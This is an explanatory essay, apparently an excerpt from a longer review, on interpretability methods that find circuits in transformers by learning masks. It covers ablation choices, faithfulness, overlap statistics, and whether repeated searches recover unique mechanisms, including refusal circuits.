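# Safety circuits found by learned masks: uniqueness, stability and faithfulness

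## Circuits, ablation and overlap

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers credit with one behaviour, such as declining a harmful request. One way to find a circuit is to learn a mask. The researcher attaches an on/off switch to each part of the model, keeps the model's weights fixed, and uses gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that also trains networks) to find which switches can be turned off without losing the behaviour. The parts left on form the circuit.

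Repeating the search on the same model can produce a different circuit. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) learned several masks independently on one version of a language model. Each search returned a circuit that refuses harmful prompts by itself. But of the parts that appeared in either of two such circuits, only about a quarter appeared in both.

A result like this has at least three possible explanations. The mask may find the model's mechanism for refusing, plus some irrelevant parts that change from run to run. The model may hold many circuits for refusal, any of which is sufficient. Or the search may build a circuit that produces refusals from parts that the intact model never uses in that combination. The figure of one quarter is consistent with all three. Much of the evidence that could distinguish them comes from simpler tasks than refusal, and from attribution methods,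 which score each part of a model and keep the highest-scoring parts without training a mask.

### A transformer as a graph

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from this stream and add to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks transform the information at a single token. If x is the stream as it enters a layer with twelve heads, then, leaving aside some rescaling, the layer computes

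x′ = x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x), and then x″ = x′ + m(x′),

where each h is a head and m is the MLP block. Nothing overwrites the stream. Each component adds a term, and every later component reads the running sum. So a researcher can ask what would happen if one particular reader stopped receiving one particular writer's term, while everyone else went on receiving it. That connection between a writer and a reader is an edge.

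GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards but still a standard test model in the field, has twelve layers with twelve heads each. Every head has three separate inputs, which govern where it looks and what it copies, and each input can read from the embedded text and from every component in earlier layers. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in total: 31,320 into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output. A circuit is a subset of this graph. It can be a set of edges, a set of components or, as in the refusal case, a set of individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

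### The indirect object task

Most experiments on whether circuits repeat use a single small task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task. In one example, the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of such prompts.

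A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced by hand a circuit of 26 attention heads that seems to follow this procedure. Some heads detect that John has already appeared, others steer attention away from John, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. The task is convenient because the correct answer is a single token that nobody disputes. Refusal has neither advantage, so applying IOI results to safety requires some care.

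### Ablation

To test a circuit, researchers run the model with some of its parts disabled. They can't just delete a component, because later components take its output as input. Instead, they replace that output with another value, and the choice of value matters a good deal.

The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the usual average output as a kind of offset. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, and instead used an average over prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The ablated head's output still contains the information that a name belongs here, but not which name. The third option is the component's output on one swapped input, for example the same sentence with Gary and Nora in the first clause and Naomi in the second.

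Replacing a component's activation with its average, or with its activation on a different input, removes what varies between prompts but preserves what stays constant. The disabled components therefore still supply constant information to the circuit being tested. Zero ablation removes that information too. Some circuits still pass under zero ablation, and these are standalone circuits, which Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) call sheaves in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.

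A toy model shows how much the choice of ablation matters. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a small transformer whose weights a compiler had generated from a known program, so the right answer was available. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge in the model carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, so the edge looks useless, but setting it to zero breaks the program. Miller and colleagues conclude that whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on which ablation is used, and I see no way around that conclusion for any circuit in a larger model either.

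A second choice is how much to disable at once. Ablating a component changes the input to every later component that reads from it, while ablating an edge changes the input to only one. Wang and colleagues scored their circuit by ablating components outside it, and it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%. A test can also inflate the score by measuring a larger circuit than the one reported. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC, a method that removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when the test let each component in the circuit keep all its outgoing edges, not just those ACDC had selected.

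### Sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness

A circuit is sufficient if it performs the task when everything outside it is ablated. It is necessary if the rest of the model fails at the task when the circuit is ablated. A circuit can easily have one property without the other. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers if either one fires. Either circuit is sufficient, so neither is necessary. Conversely, the component that first reads in the text is necessary for nearly every task but can perform almost none on its own.

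Faithfulness is a stricter requirement and has two parts. The first is that the circuit's outputs should match the full model's. A circuit can pass both of the earlier tests without meeting this requirement. The refusal circuits of Yu and colleagues refused 100% of harmful prompts when run alone, and the rest of each model refused none, so the circuits appear both sufficient and necessary. But they do not reproduce the behavior of the intact models, which had no safety training and refused only 16% to 48% of the same prompts.

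Miller and colleagues found that the hand-traced IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but differs greatly from it on many individual prompts. Mahale compared thousands of IOI circuits from attribution methods, prompt by prompt. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong about 60% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracies (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement).

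The second part of faithfulness is that the circuit should compute its answers the same way the intact model does. This is much harder to test because ablation can change how the rest of the model behaves. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers in GPT-2 small at once, performance fell by only 5% because other heads, which do not normally move the name, did so instead. A search could in principle return a circuit built on these backup heads. That circuit would give the right answers but poorly describe how the model computes them on an ordinary prompt.

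Wang and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, which they call completeness. F(M) is the model's average preference for the right name, and F(C) is the circuit's. If the circuit includes everything the model relies on, then removing any set of components K from both should leave F(C without K) close to F(M without K). In the side-by-side example, suppose C is one of the two circuits and K is all of C. Removing K leaves the circuit empty and it fails, but the model still works using the other circuit, so the gap between the two scores shows that C is incomplete.

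Their own results show that matching outputs is too easy a standard. A simplified version of the IOI circuit, without the backup heads, came within 0.1 of the model's score of 3.56, while the full 26-head circuit missed by 0.46. But the simplified circuit did worse than the full one on completeness under random removals. When a search selected the most damaging set of removals, K, even the full circuit diverged from the model by as much as 3.09.

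### Uniqueness and stability

Faithfulness describes how one circuit relates to the model. Uniqueness means that only one circuit in the model, or one family of near-identical circuits, meets a given list of criteria. Stability means that the search method returns nearly the same circuit when the random seed, the settings or the data change. Stability does not imply uniqueness, because a method could return the same circuit every time even if very different circuits also meet the criteria.

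In the earlier model with two identical circuits side by side, a search that always examines components in the same order will return the same circuit on every run, so the result is stable even though the circuit is not unique. If the search instead breaks ties at random, it can return different circuits on different runs. The result is then unstable, although each circuit is a real working part of the model.

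A circuit can also be unique even when search results are unstable. If only one circuit meets the criteria but a noisy search often stops before reaching it, runs will return different circuits. Those differences are evidence about the search rather than the model.

Neither stability nor uniqueness guarantees faithfulness. A program that ignores the model and always returns the first 200 edges on the list is perfectly stable. And if the right name comes first in every test prompt, there might be a unique smallest circuit that scores perfectly by copying the first name, even though the full model works by discarding the repeated name.

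### Overlap and its chance level

Claims about stability need a measure of how alike two circuits are. The usual one divides the number of items in both circuits by the number in either:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Papers call this intersection over union (IoU) or Jaccard similarity. It runs from 0 to 1. When two circuits of equal size partly overlap, it is lower than the fraction of each circuit that they share. For example, an overlap of 26% means that each contains about 41% of the other.

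An overlap between two circuits is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap expected by chance. If two circuits of sizes a and b are drawn at random from a graph with E edges, each edge of the first has a probability of b/E of being in the second, so the two share about ab/E edges. The graph for GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so two random 200-edge circuits share about 200 × 200 / 32,491, or 1.2 edges. Together they contain about 399 different edges, and dividing the shared edges by this total gives a chance overlap of 0.3%. For two circuits of equal size k, the chance overlap is about k/(2E − k), which is 0.8% at 500 edges.

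Chance overlap is so low that nearly any method looks good by comparison. Mahale reports that the median pair of attribution circuits overlaps by 4%, many times the chance level for circuits of a typical size, and rightly gives this little weight. Overlap is also misleading unless the circuits are similar in size, and those in this comparison ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit cannot overlap a 10,000-edge circuit by more than 0.1%, even if it lies wholly inside it, so these size differences lower the reported figure.

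The measured overlap between two circuits also depends on whether one counts edges or components. Chen and colleagues used learned masks to find two IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, with a penalty that discouraged the second search from reusing edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Chance would give about 46 shared edges. Counted by components, the same circuits overlap by 64%, but each touches roughly 70% of all components, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. The circuits therefore share about twice as many edges as expected by chance, while their component overlap is only about 1.2 times the chance level.

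By the same calculation, the refusal circuits overlap far more than random selections would. Each keeps under 1% of the available neurons, so chance would give an overlap of at most 0.5%, compared with the observed 26%. The measure only compares which parts the circuits contain, so it cannot show whether the parts that differ have different functions.

Some papers report the overlap of many circuits at once, as the number of edges common to all runs divided by the number that appear in at least one run. This figure is always lower than the overlap between pairs, often much lower, mostly because each new run can only remove edges from the common set and add edges to the combined set.

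The joint overlap between circuits can fall as more runs are compared, even if the method is equally stable. For example, a method might always keep the same 10 core edges and add 100 more, drawn at random from a pool of 300 useful ones. Two runs would share about 43 of their 177 combined edges, an overlap of 25%. Across ten runs, only the core edges would appear in every circuit, while the combined set would grow to about 305 edges, so the joint overlap would be 3%.

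Chen and colleagues observed this pattern with learned masks on IOI, changing only the seed and applying no penalty for reuse. After two runs, 292 of the 1,576 edges found were in both circuits (18.5%). After ten runs, 32 of 4,752 were in every circuit (0.7%), and after twenty, 20 of 6,560 (0.3%). Those 20 edges are a small core that chance cannot explain. The circuits had about 1,000 edges each, and three random circuits of that size would share roughly one edge, while twenty would share none. The chance level for two 200-edge circuits is also 0.3%, but it does not apply to twenty circuits of this size.

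## How a mask is learned, and why it might find the model's mechanism

Chen and colleagues changed only the seed between their twenty runs. A seed affects a search only through its random steps, so what their result implies about the model depends on what those steps are.

### What the search minimises

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and each can be kept or removed, so there are 2^32,491 possible circuits, far too many to try. Mask-learning methods search them with gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each adjustable number would affect the loss, a score of how badly the network is doing, and then moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work if each edge can only be on or off, because that setting can't change by a tiny amount. The methods therefore let edges be partly on during training and round each one to fully on or off at the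 end.

Let zᵢ be the setting of switch i, from 0 (off) to 1 (on), and let θᵢ be the trainable number that controls it. A large positive θᵢ pushes zᵢ towards 1, and a large negative one pushes it towards 0. Later components then receive

zᵢ × (the real value) + (1 − zᵢ) × (the replacement value),

where the replacement is whatever the chosen ablation supplies. The search adjusts the θs to minimise

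average over prompts of D(masked model, target) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

D is the task loss, which measures how far the masked model's answer is from a target, either the correct answer or the intact model's own answer. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ to the total loss for each switch left on. Without the penalty, leaving every switch on is a perfect solution if the target is the model's own answer, while with only the penalty, the best solution is to turn every switch off.

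The choice of λ strongly affects the circuit a mask finds. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) tested a range of λ values when training masks over the neurons of a small model that edits strings of symbols. With λ at 10⁻², the circuit for copying a string kept 2.2% of the model's activations and scored 0.23 for similarity to the model's outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ at 10⁻⁶, it kept 30% and scored 0.999.

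### Softening the switches

One common way to make a switch adjustable, the hard-concrete distribution, relies on random noise. At every training step the computer draws a fresh random number u between 0 and 1 for each switch. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) then compute

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + θ) / 0.66), and z = 1.2s − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1.

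Here σ is the sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The stretching and cutting off make settings of exactly 0 or 1 possible. With θ = 0, the switch is fully off in 17% of draws, fully on in another 17%, and somewhere between in the rest. With θ = 3, it is fully on in about 80% of draws and fully off in about 1%. The penalty depends on the probability that z is above zero, which is σ(θ + 1.58), a smooth function of θ that gradients can pass through.

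The Gumbel-sigmoid method draws the same kind of noise but rounds s immediately, setting z to 1 if s exceeds 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The model therefore always runs with each switch fully on or fully off. Rounding has no useful gradient, so backpropagation treats the rounding step as if it had left s unchanged. This is called a straight-through estimator, and its gradient is inexact but usually good enough for training. Each switch is on with probability σ(θ), so the penalty is the expected number of switches that are on, or that number as a share of the total.

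Mondorf and colleagues use a third method, continuous sparsification, which has no noise. It sets each switch to z = σ(βθ) and raises β on a fixed schedule from 1 to a maximum of 100 to 300. If θ = 0.05, the switch is at 0.51 when β is 1 and above 0.9999 when β is 200. Raising β therefore pushes the switches towards fully on or fully off, and at the end every switch with a positive θ stays on.

### A search with three switches

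Consider a toy model with three components. A and B each detect that John has already appeared in the sentence, and C moves the other name to the output. The model answers correctly if C is on and at least one of A and B is on. Writing A, B and C for the switch settings, and using zero ablation,

answer = C × (A + B − A × B), and loss = (1 − answer)² + 0.1 × (A + B + C).

| Switches on | Answer | Task loss | Penalty | Total |
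|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B, C | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Two circuits tie for the lowest loss. (If λ were above 0.5 instead of 0.1, the empty circuit would beat both.)

Suppose a method scores each component by removing it from the full model. Removing C ruins the answer, but removing only A or only B changes nothing, because the other is still there. If the method keeps only components with high scores, it keeps just C, which cannot do the task by itself.

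Gradient descent avoids this. If it starts at A = 0.6, B = 0.5 and C = 0.5, all three rise at first, C fastest. By the time C is close to 1, A is at about 0.73 and B at about 0.57. The answer is now nearly right, so the penalty of 0.1 exceeds B's contribution and B starts to fall. A rises to compensate. The search ends with B at 0 and the other two near 0.97, and rounding gives the circuit A, C.

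If B had started at 0.6 and A at 0.5, the same search would have returned B and C, so a difference of 0.1 in starting values determines which circuit the search finds. If A and B start exactly equal and there is no noise, they stay equal. Both stop at about 0.63, and rounding at 0.5 keeps all three components on every run.

### How the methods differ

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, attach a switch to every edge. When an edge is off, it carries the writer's output on a swapped input. Each reader can then receive a different mixture, so the computer can't keep one running sum for the residual stream. It has to store every component's output separately, which takes a lot of memory. The task loss compares the circuit with the intact model over the whole vocabulary, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

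KL = Σ P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token)),

where P is the intact model's probability for the next token and Q is the circuit's. KL is zero only if the two agree on every token.

Edge Pruning adjusts λ during the run instead of fixing it in advance. The researcher chooses what share of edges to remove, the target rises steadily from zero to that share over most of the run, and λ adjusts to keep the search on target. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each component its own switch, because the search had difficulty reaching very small circuits with edge switches alone.

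In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) object that swapped inputs are too gentle a test. They measured how much the values passed along GPT-2's edges change on the IOI task when the names change. The cosine similarity between the original and swapped values was 0.996, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, compared with 0.60 for an unrelated sentence. This shows that a swap preserves most of the signal, but not that it gives away the answer, because the difference between Mary and Nora may be a very small part of those values.

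Their method, DiscoGP, uses zero ablation instead, so it looks for standalone circuits. It trains switches on individual weights and edges. The task loss rewards the circuit for giving high probability to the intact model's top answer. A completeness term penalises the rest of the model, run without the circuit, for any departure from equal probabilities across the possible answers.

On IOI, DiscoGP kept 1.8% of the weights and 2.0% of the edges. The circuit chose the right name on every test prompt, while the rest of the model chose it 49% of the time, which is chance. The 49% result is weaker evidence that the circuit is necessary than it seems, because the completeness term trained the mask to produce it. Including any part whose removal disrupts the answer helps lower that term, even if the part has nothing to do with names.

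A circuit can give the same top answer as the model and still have a very different output distribution. Haider and colleagues ran Edge Pruning and DiscoGP on IOI and measured each circuit's KL divergence from GPT-2 over the full vocabulary, which was 0.17 for Edge Pruning and 6.7 for DiscoGP. The DiscoGP paper reports a KL divergence of only 0.02, but it counts only the candidate answers. DiscoGP's circuit also prefers the right name much more strongly than GPT-2 does. Its preference was 8.75, against 3.62 for Edge Pruning's circuit and the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues had measured for GPT-2 on their own set of prompts. DiscoGP is still in use, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies it to audio models.

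Haider and colleagues went back to swapped inputs because they worry that zero and average ablation push the model into unfamiliar states, so that the surviving parts may be compensating for the damage. They place switches on whole attention and MLP blocks, individual heads and individual neurons, all at once. Switching off a block also switches off everything inside it. For GPT-2 small this takes 55,465 trainable numbers. The loss combines the KL divergence with a term that penalizes a gap between the right and wrong answers that is below a set minimum. On IOI the search removed 76% of the heads, half the MLP blocks and well over half of the MLP neurons, and the circuit still chose correctly on 96% of prompts. Its KL divergence, 0.47, was worse than Edge Pruning's. But Edge Pruning had kept some part of every MLP block, so the two circuits differ greatly in what they leave out.

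In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which should make circuits easier to isolate. They then trained masks for 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. The masks cover neurons and other single channels, and switching a channel off replaces its value with its average over the model's training text. Each channel is either fully on or fully off, so the masks are trained with an approximate gradient much like the straight-through trick. The task loss compares the masked model's answer with the correct answer, not with the intact model's answer.

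| Method | Switches on | An off switch supplies | Target of the task loss | Random draws besides data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues) | edges and components | value on a swapped input | model's full output | starting values, every step |
| DiscoGP (Yu and colleagues, 2024) | weights and edges | zero | model's top answer | every step |
| Node-level masks (Haider and colleagues) | blocks, heads, neurons | value on a swapped input | model's full output, plus a gap in favour of the right answer | every step |
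| Weight-sparse pruning (Gao and colleagues) | neurons and channels | average over training text | correct answer | starting values |
| Continuous sparsification (Mondorf and colleagues) | neurons | average or zero | model's full output | none |

### Where chance and choice enter

The seed controls at most three things: the starting values of the θs, the noise in the switches, and the order of the training prompts. In the three-switch example, different starting values were enough to change the circuit. Noise can also change it, because A gains an early lead if B happens to be off for several draws in a row. Prompt order usually has a smaller effect, since each pass covers the same data, but it can still break a near-tie.

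The researcher chooses everything else: what the switches control, which prompts define the task, what replaces a part that is switched off, what the task loss compares, and how strong the penalty is. Rerunning with a new seed doesn't change these choices. Mondorf and colleagues found notable differences between the circuits found with average ablation and those found with zero ablation, even where the zero-ablated circuits matched the model well.

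The methods also differ in how they round the final mask. Haider and colleagues keep a switch if it is above zero in more than half of its draws. A switch that barely passes is fully on in only 4% of draws, but the final circuit turns it fully on. Bhaskar and colleagues average the settings of all switches and find the threshold that keeps that share of them. This threshold usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8. Gao and colleagues add or remove components until the circuit just reaches a fixed task loss, then rescale its outputs.

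Researchers also choose which run, and which point in it, to report. Bhaskar and colleagues always use the mask from the end of training, while the DiscoGP paper reports the saved version with the best validation accuracy. Gao and colleagues retune the settings for each combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs. They say the early results are generally poor and improve dramatically by the end. Their published circuits are therefore the best of many searches, and a single untuned run might return a quite different circuit.

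### The case that masks find the mechanism

Chen and colleagues point out that much circuit research assumes functional anisotropy, their term for the idea that each function of a network has a unique, or nearly unique, internal mechanism that stands out from the alternatives. If that is true, a good enough search should find the mechanism from almost any starting point. Learning a mask involves so many decisions that one might doubt it finds anything that was in the model beforehand, but there is some evidence that masks do.

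Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning, which learns a mask, with two methods that assess edges one at a time, ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP), on GPT-2 small. EAP estimates every edge's effect from gradients. Unlike earlier studies, they kept the test prompts separate from those used in the search. On IOI with 30 sentence templates, all three methods removed about 96.6% of the edges. The KL divergence from the model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP, while choosing at random between the two names gives 0.69.

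Edge Pruning also matched ACDC's best IOI circuits with about 390 edges instead of 1,040. The gap between the methods was much smaller on two simpler tasks, IOI with a single template and choosing "he" or "she" after a name. We would expect this if the advantage comes from handling interactions, as in the three-switch example, because simple tasks presumably involve fewer of them. Gao and colleagues also found that learned masks gave much smaller circuits than attribution at every level of task loss. These results concern the first part of faithfulness, matching the model's outputs. A search that trains for a close match should get one, so the comparison does not settle whether the circuit computes its answers the way the model does.

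It is easier to test whether a mask finds a model's mechanism when that mechanism is already known. A compiler called Tracr produces such models, and Edge Pruning recovered the circuits of two of them exactly. One runs the letter-x program from the earlier toy model, and the other reverses a list. Mondorf and colleagues did the same at the level of individual neurons for four string operations. One of their compiled models is supposed to repeat the last symbol of a string but gets only 42% of its answers right, and the mask reproduced that performance. A mask could in principle change a model's behaviour, but this one did not correct the model's mistakes.

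These successes are weaker evidence about GPT-2 than one would like. The compiled models have between one and six layers, and compiling a program does not require backup routes of the kind that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2. If only one route exists, a search cannot pick the wrong one. The settings also needed careful tuning. For the list-reversing program, Bhaskar and colleagues found it easy to penalise too much or too little, and solved the problem with a much longer run and a more aggressive target. One can tell when the tuning has worked if the correct circuit is already known, but nobody has that check for a refusal circuit.

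Bhaskar and colleagues ran a more direct test on GPT-2. They measured how much the output changed when they removed each of a circuit's edges, first from the circuit and then from the full model. Across four tasks, the two effects rose together almost linearly, and every edge that was important in the full model was also important in the circuit. This is relevant to the second part of faithfulness, because if the search had built the circuit from parts the model doesn't use, many of the circuit's edges could be removed from the full model without harm.

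Removing some edges did disturb the circuit slightly while leaving the model unaffected, and Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the full model has backups which the circuit lacks. Similarly, in the three-switch example, removing A destroys the circuit A, C but does nothing to the model. The test also covers only edges inside the circuit, so it can't reveal a second mechanism that the search left out.

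Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges and is about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". The researchers searched for a circuit once with prompts that gave an instruction and once with prompts that gave three solved examples.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction prompts | Accuracy, example prompts |
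|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| From instruction prompts | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| From example prompts | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

The two circuits came from separate searches on different prompts, yet they share 653 edges, when less than one would be expected by chance. Their overlap score is 35%, and the shared edges alone can do much of the task. A search that built circuits arbitrarily would be unlikely to find so many of the same edges twice. However, the accuracies slightly overstate how well the circuits match the model, because each circuit gave the same answer as the model on only about 90% of the prompts of its own type. Also, each prompt type had only one search, and without a repeat on the same prompts, we can't tell how much of the difference between the circuits comes from the prompts and how much from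 the search.

The best evidence that a mask can expose a real mechanism comes from a weight-sparse model. Among other tasks, Gao and colleagues studied how the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. In the circuit, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head triggers two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this description is right, the model should make two odd mistakes. Stray open brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a flat list with two brackets. A very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close the list with only one.

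Both tricks worked. The long lists caused mistakes in the unpruned model and in ordinary dense models of similar ability. A circuit that existed only in the masked network should not predict new mistakes in the intact one. This evidence has limits. Gao and colleagues trimmed the circuit by hand after the search, chose it partly for its simplicity, and trained the model to have few connections. They also say that average ablation is not a full test of faithfulness. Still, predicting new mistakes is a much harder test than matching outputs on familiar prompts, and few learned circuits have been tested this way.

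### Five identical masks

If masks find a unique mechanism, repeated searches should find the same circuit. Mondorf and colleagues trained five masks with different seeds for the operation "prepend", which takes two strings and puts the second before the first. All five circuits contained exactly the same neurons, an overlap of 1.0. The circuits were large, at 39% of the model's activations, but random selections of that size would have an overlap of only about 0.24. The researchers say that other operations behaved the same way, under both average and zero ablation.

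The model may be part of the explanation, because a specialised model might well have fewer alternative circuits. This one has about 58 million parameters and was trained only on ten string operations and their combinations. GPT-2 was trained on general text, which put no particular pressure on it to develop one clean circuit for any single task. Two facts weaken this argument. The model was trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step and so tends to favour redundancy. The circuit also takes up 39% of the activations, which hardly suggests a compact, isolated mechanism.

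The search method probably explains more. Continuous sparsification adds no random noise, and every switch for the prepend task started at the same value, θ = 0. The remaining source of randomness that Mondorf and colleagues mention is the shuffling of the data, but the search passed over the 16,000 training examples 500 times, so their order should have had little effect. All five searches therefore followed nearly the same path from the same starting point, and they should end at the same circuit even if the model contained many others that were just as good.

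So the result shows that this method finds a stable circuit in this model when the data order changes, but not whether that circuit is unique. A better test would keep the method and give each run different starting values. Edge Pruning varies the starting values and also draws noise at every step. Over twelve seeds on GPT-2, its circuits matched the model about equally well, but most pairs overlapped by only 0.5 to 0.7.

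## The case that one behaviour has many circuits

The differences between Edge Pruning's twelve circuits may come from a noisy search. But GPT-2 may also contain several circuits that perform the task, in which case no improvement to the search would make every run find the same one.

### Two parts that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, gives the smallest example of one behaviour with many circuits. The model takes an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X. The output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X. Ablation sets everything outside the circuit to zero.

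| Circuit | Output | Inputs it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | X | none |
| A only | X | none |
| B only | X | none |
| neither | 0 | every input with X = 1 |

Three of the four circuits match the model perfectly. A preference for small circuits rules out the first but leaves A and B tied. Swapping the two parts doesn't change the model, so nothing in the model justifies choosing one over the other.

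A stricter test does help here. Suppose a researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0. The full model then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both parts matches the model each time. The completeness test of Wang and colleagues gives the same result. A mask trained with a sparsity penalty will tend to miss this circuit, just as the three-switch search dropped B.

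When there are only two parts, the interventions that matter are easy to list. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate redundant routes. This is especially true if some routes operate only on certain inputs.

### Every circuit in a small network

The A-or-B model is redundant by design, but a trained network might not be. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check exhaustively, so their results don't depend on a search method such as learned masks or attribution.

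The main example from Méloux and colleagues is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits the neuron's activations. The average circuit had 536 consistent interpretations, so the network had about 45,500 explanations in total.

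They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a formula for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they transplanted activations from one input to another and checked that the output changed as the formula predicts. Two formulas gave 159 perfect matches in total, with some for each. The same kind of intervention settled how the A-or-B model works, but it does not always single out one explanation.

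As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. These are undercounts because the search only included circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

The relevant count for whether a mask should return the same circuit twice is 85, though, because most of the 45,500 comes from different interpretations of the same neurons, which would not change a mask. Even 85 probably overstates the number of separate routes, because the enumeration counts a circuit again if it still works after gaining a harmless edge. It would count three circuits in the A-or-B model, which has only two routes.

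Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question this criterion, because it would mean dismissing an entirely different explanation for having one extra node.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. They had expected a network that computes more gates to use its neurons more efficiently. A language model performs a huge number of tasks, so it may have less redundancy per task than an XOR network.

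Their other extension supports the opposite conclusion. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They then enumerated circuits only in its small final part, using the real activations from the earlier layers as input, and found 3,209 that worked. Joining any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network. Untrained networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations, so training does not create the ambiguity.

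### A penalty for reusing edges

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of GPT-2 small, but a researcher can search for a second circuit that avoids the first. Chen and colleagues did this with learned masks. They used DiscoGP on edges alone and kept only prompts that the full model answers correctly. After one search had returned a circuit R, they added a term to the loss for the next:

overlap penalty = (1/E) × the sum of σ(θ) over the edges in R,

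where E is the number of edges in the model and σ(θ) is the probability that an edge's switch is on. The sparsity penalty has the same form but covers every edge. If the two terms have weights λₛ and λₒ, a new edge costs λₛ/E and an edge from the earlier circuit costs (λₛ + λₒ)/E. The search can still reuse an edge, but only if the edge is worth the extra price.

This procedure produced the two IOI circuits that share 96 edges, and both gave the right name on every prompt. Their overlap of 4.1% is about twice the chance level of 1.9% (about 46 shared edges), although Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. Random selections would vary around 46 by only six or seven edges. The second search also selected the shared edges despite the penalty.

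Random selection is an easy baseline to beat because a working circuit has to connect the input to the output, which forces some overlap. In the least-overlapping pair of IOI circuits, most of the shared edges were in the early layers. Still, the result supports calling the circuits mostly different, but not unrelated.

Other tasks gave similar results. In this table, the accuracies and the first overlap figure are for pairs found with the penalty. The last column is for pairs that differed only in their seed.

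| Task | Example | Accuracies | Overlap with penalty | Overlap, seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "… John gave a drink to": Mary, not John | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| Gender of a pronoun | "Margaret is describing": herself, not himself | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| Number of a pronoun | "Ruth wasn't discussing": herself, not themselves | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| Number of a noun | "This woman sees these": eyes, not eye | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
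| Python documentation | the next argument of a function | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

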